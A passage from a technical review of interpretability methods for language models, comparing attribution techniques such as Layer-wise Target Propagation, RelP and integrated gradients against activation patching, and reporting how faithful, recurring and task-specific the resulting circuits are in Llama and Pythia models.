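Kamath and colleagues note that the graphs don't show why a head attended where it did, which hid the matching step in their "Aunt Sally" example, or which heads carried a link. One feature can influence another through several heads in parallel, or through chains of heads in different layers, and the graph adds all these routes into one number. Two heads that contribute 5 and −4 would appear as a link of 1, although removing either head would change the later feature by far more than 1. An LRP score for each head would show the two contributions separately.

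### Layer-wise target propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* sends part of the signal through queries and keys. It starts from the output vector of the word being explained and passes this vector backward through the frozen network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches it. Unlike RelP, the method needs no second prompt.

The method propagates the signal back through each attention head's values, queries and keys with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and through the two branches of a gated MLP with weights of 0.5 each. These defaults give the same coefficients as AttnLRP with the basic rule for linear layers, because AttnLRP halves the signal at each product. The results are therefore also evidence about AttnLRP, which the paper cites for its treatment of the softmax but does not include as a baseline.

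The paper compared its scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 prompts of the indirect-object task. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every sign agreed. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The earlier figures are more useful for finding the few heads that matter.

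These scores were far from conserving relevance. On a set of factual prompts, the total relevance at the input had a normalized error of 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient×input. The softmax absorbs some of the relevance at every layer, but the scores still identified the important heads.

Varying the weights of the routes directly tests the treatment of gates as constant. On the factual prompts, the ranking of components was best with about 20% of the weight on the value and ungated routes and 80% on queries, keys and gates. The ranking worsened sharply as the share on the value and ungated routes grew. Token rankings were best with 50% to 70% on those routes. A rule that works well for input tokens can therefore work poorly for heads and neurons, many of which matter because they control what other parts do.

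The method also ranked components by importance for a test that removes or restores them in that order. The score combines the removal and restoration results, and higher is better.

| Ranking | Factual prompts | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads ranked by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |

Scores can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer can make the answer more likely than it is in the full model. On the indirect-object task, ranking heads by activation size did best. The paper attributes this partly to explaining a single logit, which gives no credit to a component that helps by lowering a competing word's logit. Using the difference between two logits, as *RelP* does, would include the main competitor.

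The method is fast on long inputs. For questions about passages from SQuAD, it took 129 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while activation patching took 5,371.

### From single scores to circuits

Researchers often use these scores to select a circuit, a small set of components that should reproduce a behavior by itself. To test it, they replace everything outside the circuit with average activations and compute its faithfulness:

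faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing))

"Nothing" means every component has its average value. If the full model's logit difference is 4, the averaged model's is 0, and the circuit's is 3, then the faithfulness is 0.75.

*RelP* built circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M from sparse autoencoder features, using 300 sentences to find them and 100 others to test them. It compared RelP with integrated gradients, which averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two activations. The two methods found about equally faithful feature circuits, although RelP needed only one backward pass. RelP did better for circuits of neurons, and for feature circuits without the autoencoders' error terms for attention and MLPs. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed around 1,500 neurons to account for half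 of it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found much smaller neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Using RelP with the attention weights also held constant, they got nearly perfect faithfulness from about 200 neurons on the same kind of task. Much of the difference may come from what counts as a neuron. Arora and colleagues scored the activations before the MLP's last linear map, and found that this made circuits about 100 times smaller than scoring the coordinates of its output. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all their settings.

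RelP's advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues scored whole heads and MLP blocks on a public benchmark of five tasks. The score is the distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP tied with attribution patching applied to the connections between components, both averaging 0.08, and the best version with integrated gradients averaged 0.10. Arora and colleagues nonetheless call RelP the best method on this benchmark, and they reported only its best-performing variant. The norm-based method IFR averaged 0.59, not far from the random score of 0.74. IFR is at a disadvantage in a test about the difference between two answers because it ignores both the second prompt and the chosen output.

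They also checked whether high scores predicted the effect of turning neurons up or down. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these and sorted them into six groups by meaning. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron associated with capitals changed the answer from the capital to the state.

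### Whether circuits recur and belong to one task

A circuit that predicts an intervention on one prompt may not describe how the model handles the task in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks and five models, using RelP with constant attention weights and attribution patching with integrated gradients. A task's circuit again contains the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

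| Units and method | Median share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The last column compares removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits of the other tasks. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. The pattern is the same for both methods, so the choice of gradient does not explain it.

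The two methods' results differ almost as much for heads and MLP blocks as for neurons. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Some of the difference may arise because RelP took its gradient at the altered prompt alone, while the integrated-gradient method averaged gradients over five points between the prompts.

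On the indirect-object task, removing the neuron circuit left the model's accuracy unchanged, even though a drop in accuracy should be the easiest effect for a circuit to show. Perhaps attention heads perform most of the computation for this task, or other neurons compensated for the removal.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons in Llama-2-7B that serve one language. They chose neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few examples of that language, then set the neurons' outputs to zero. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 36%. But zeroing the Vietnamese neurons also lowered English accuracy, from 46% to 35%. The evidence was weaker for Chinese, where zeroing the chosen neurons lowered test accuracy less than zeroing random ones did.
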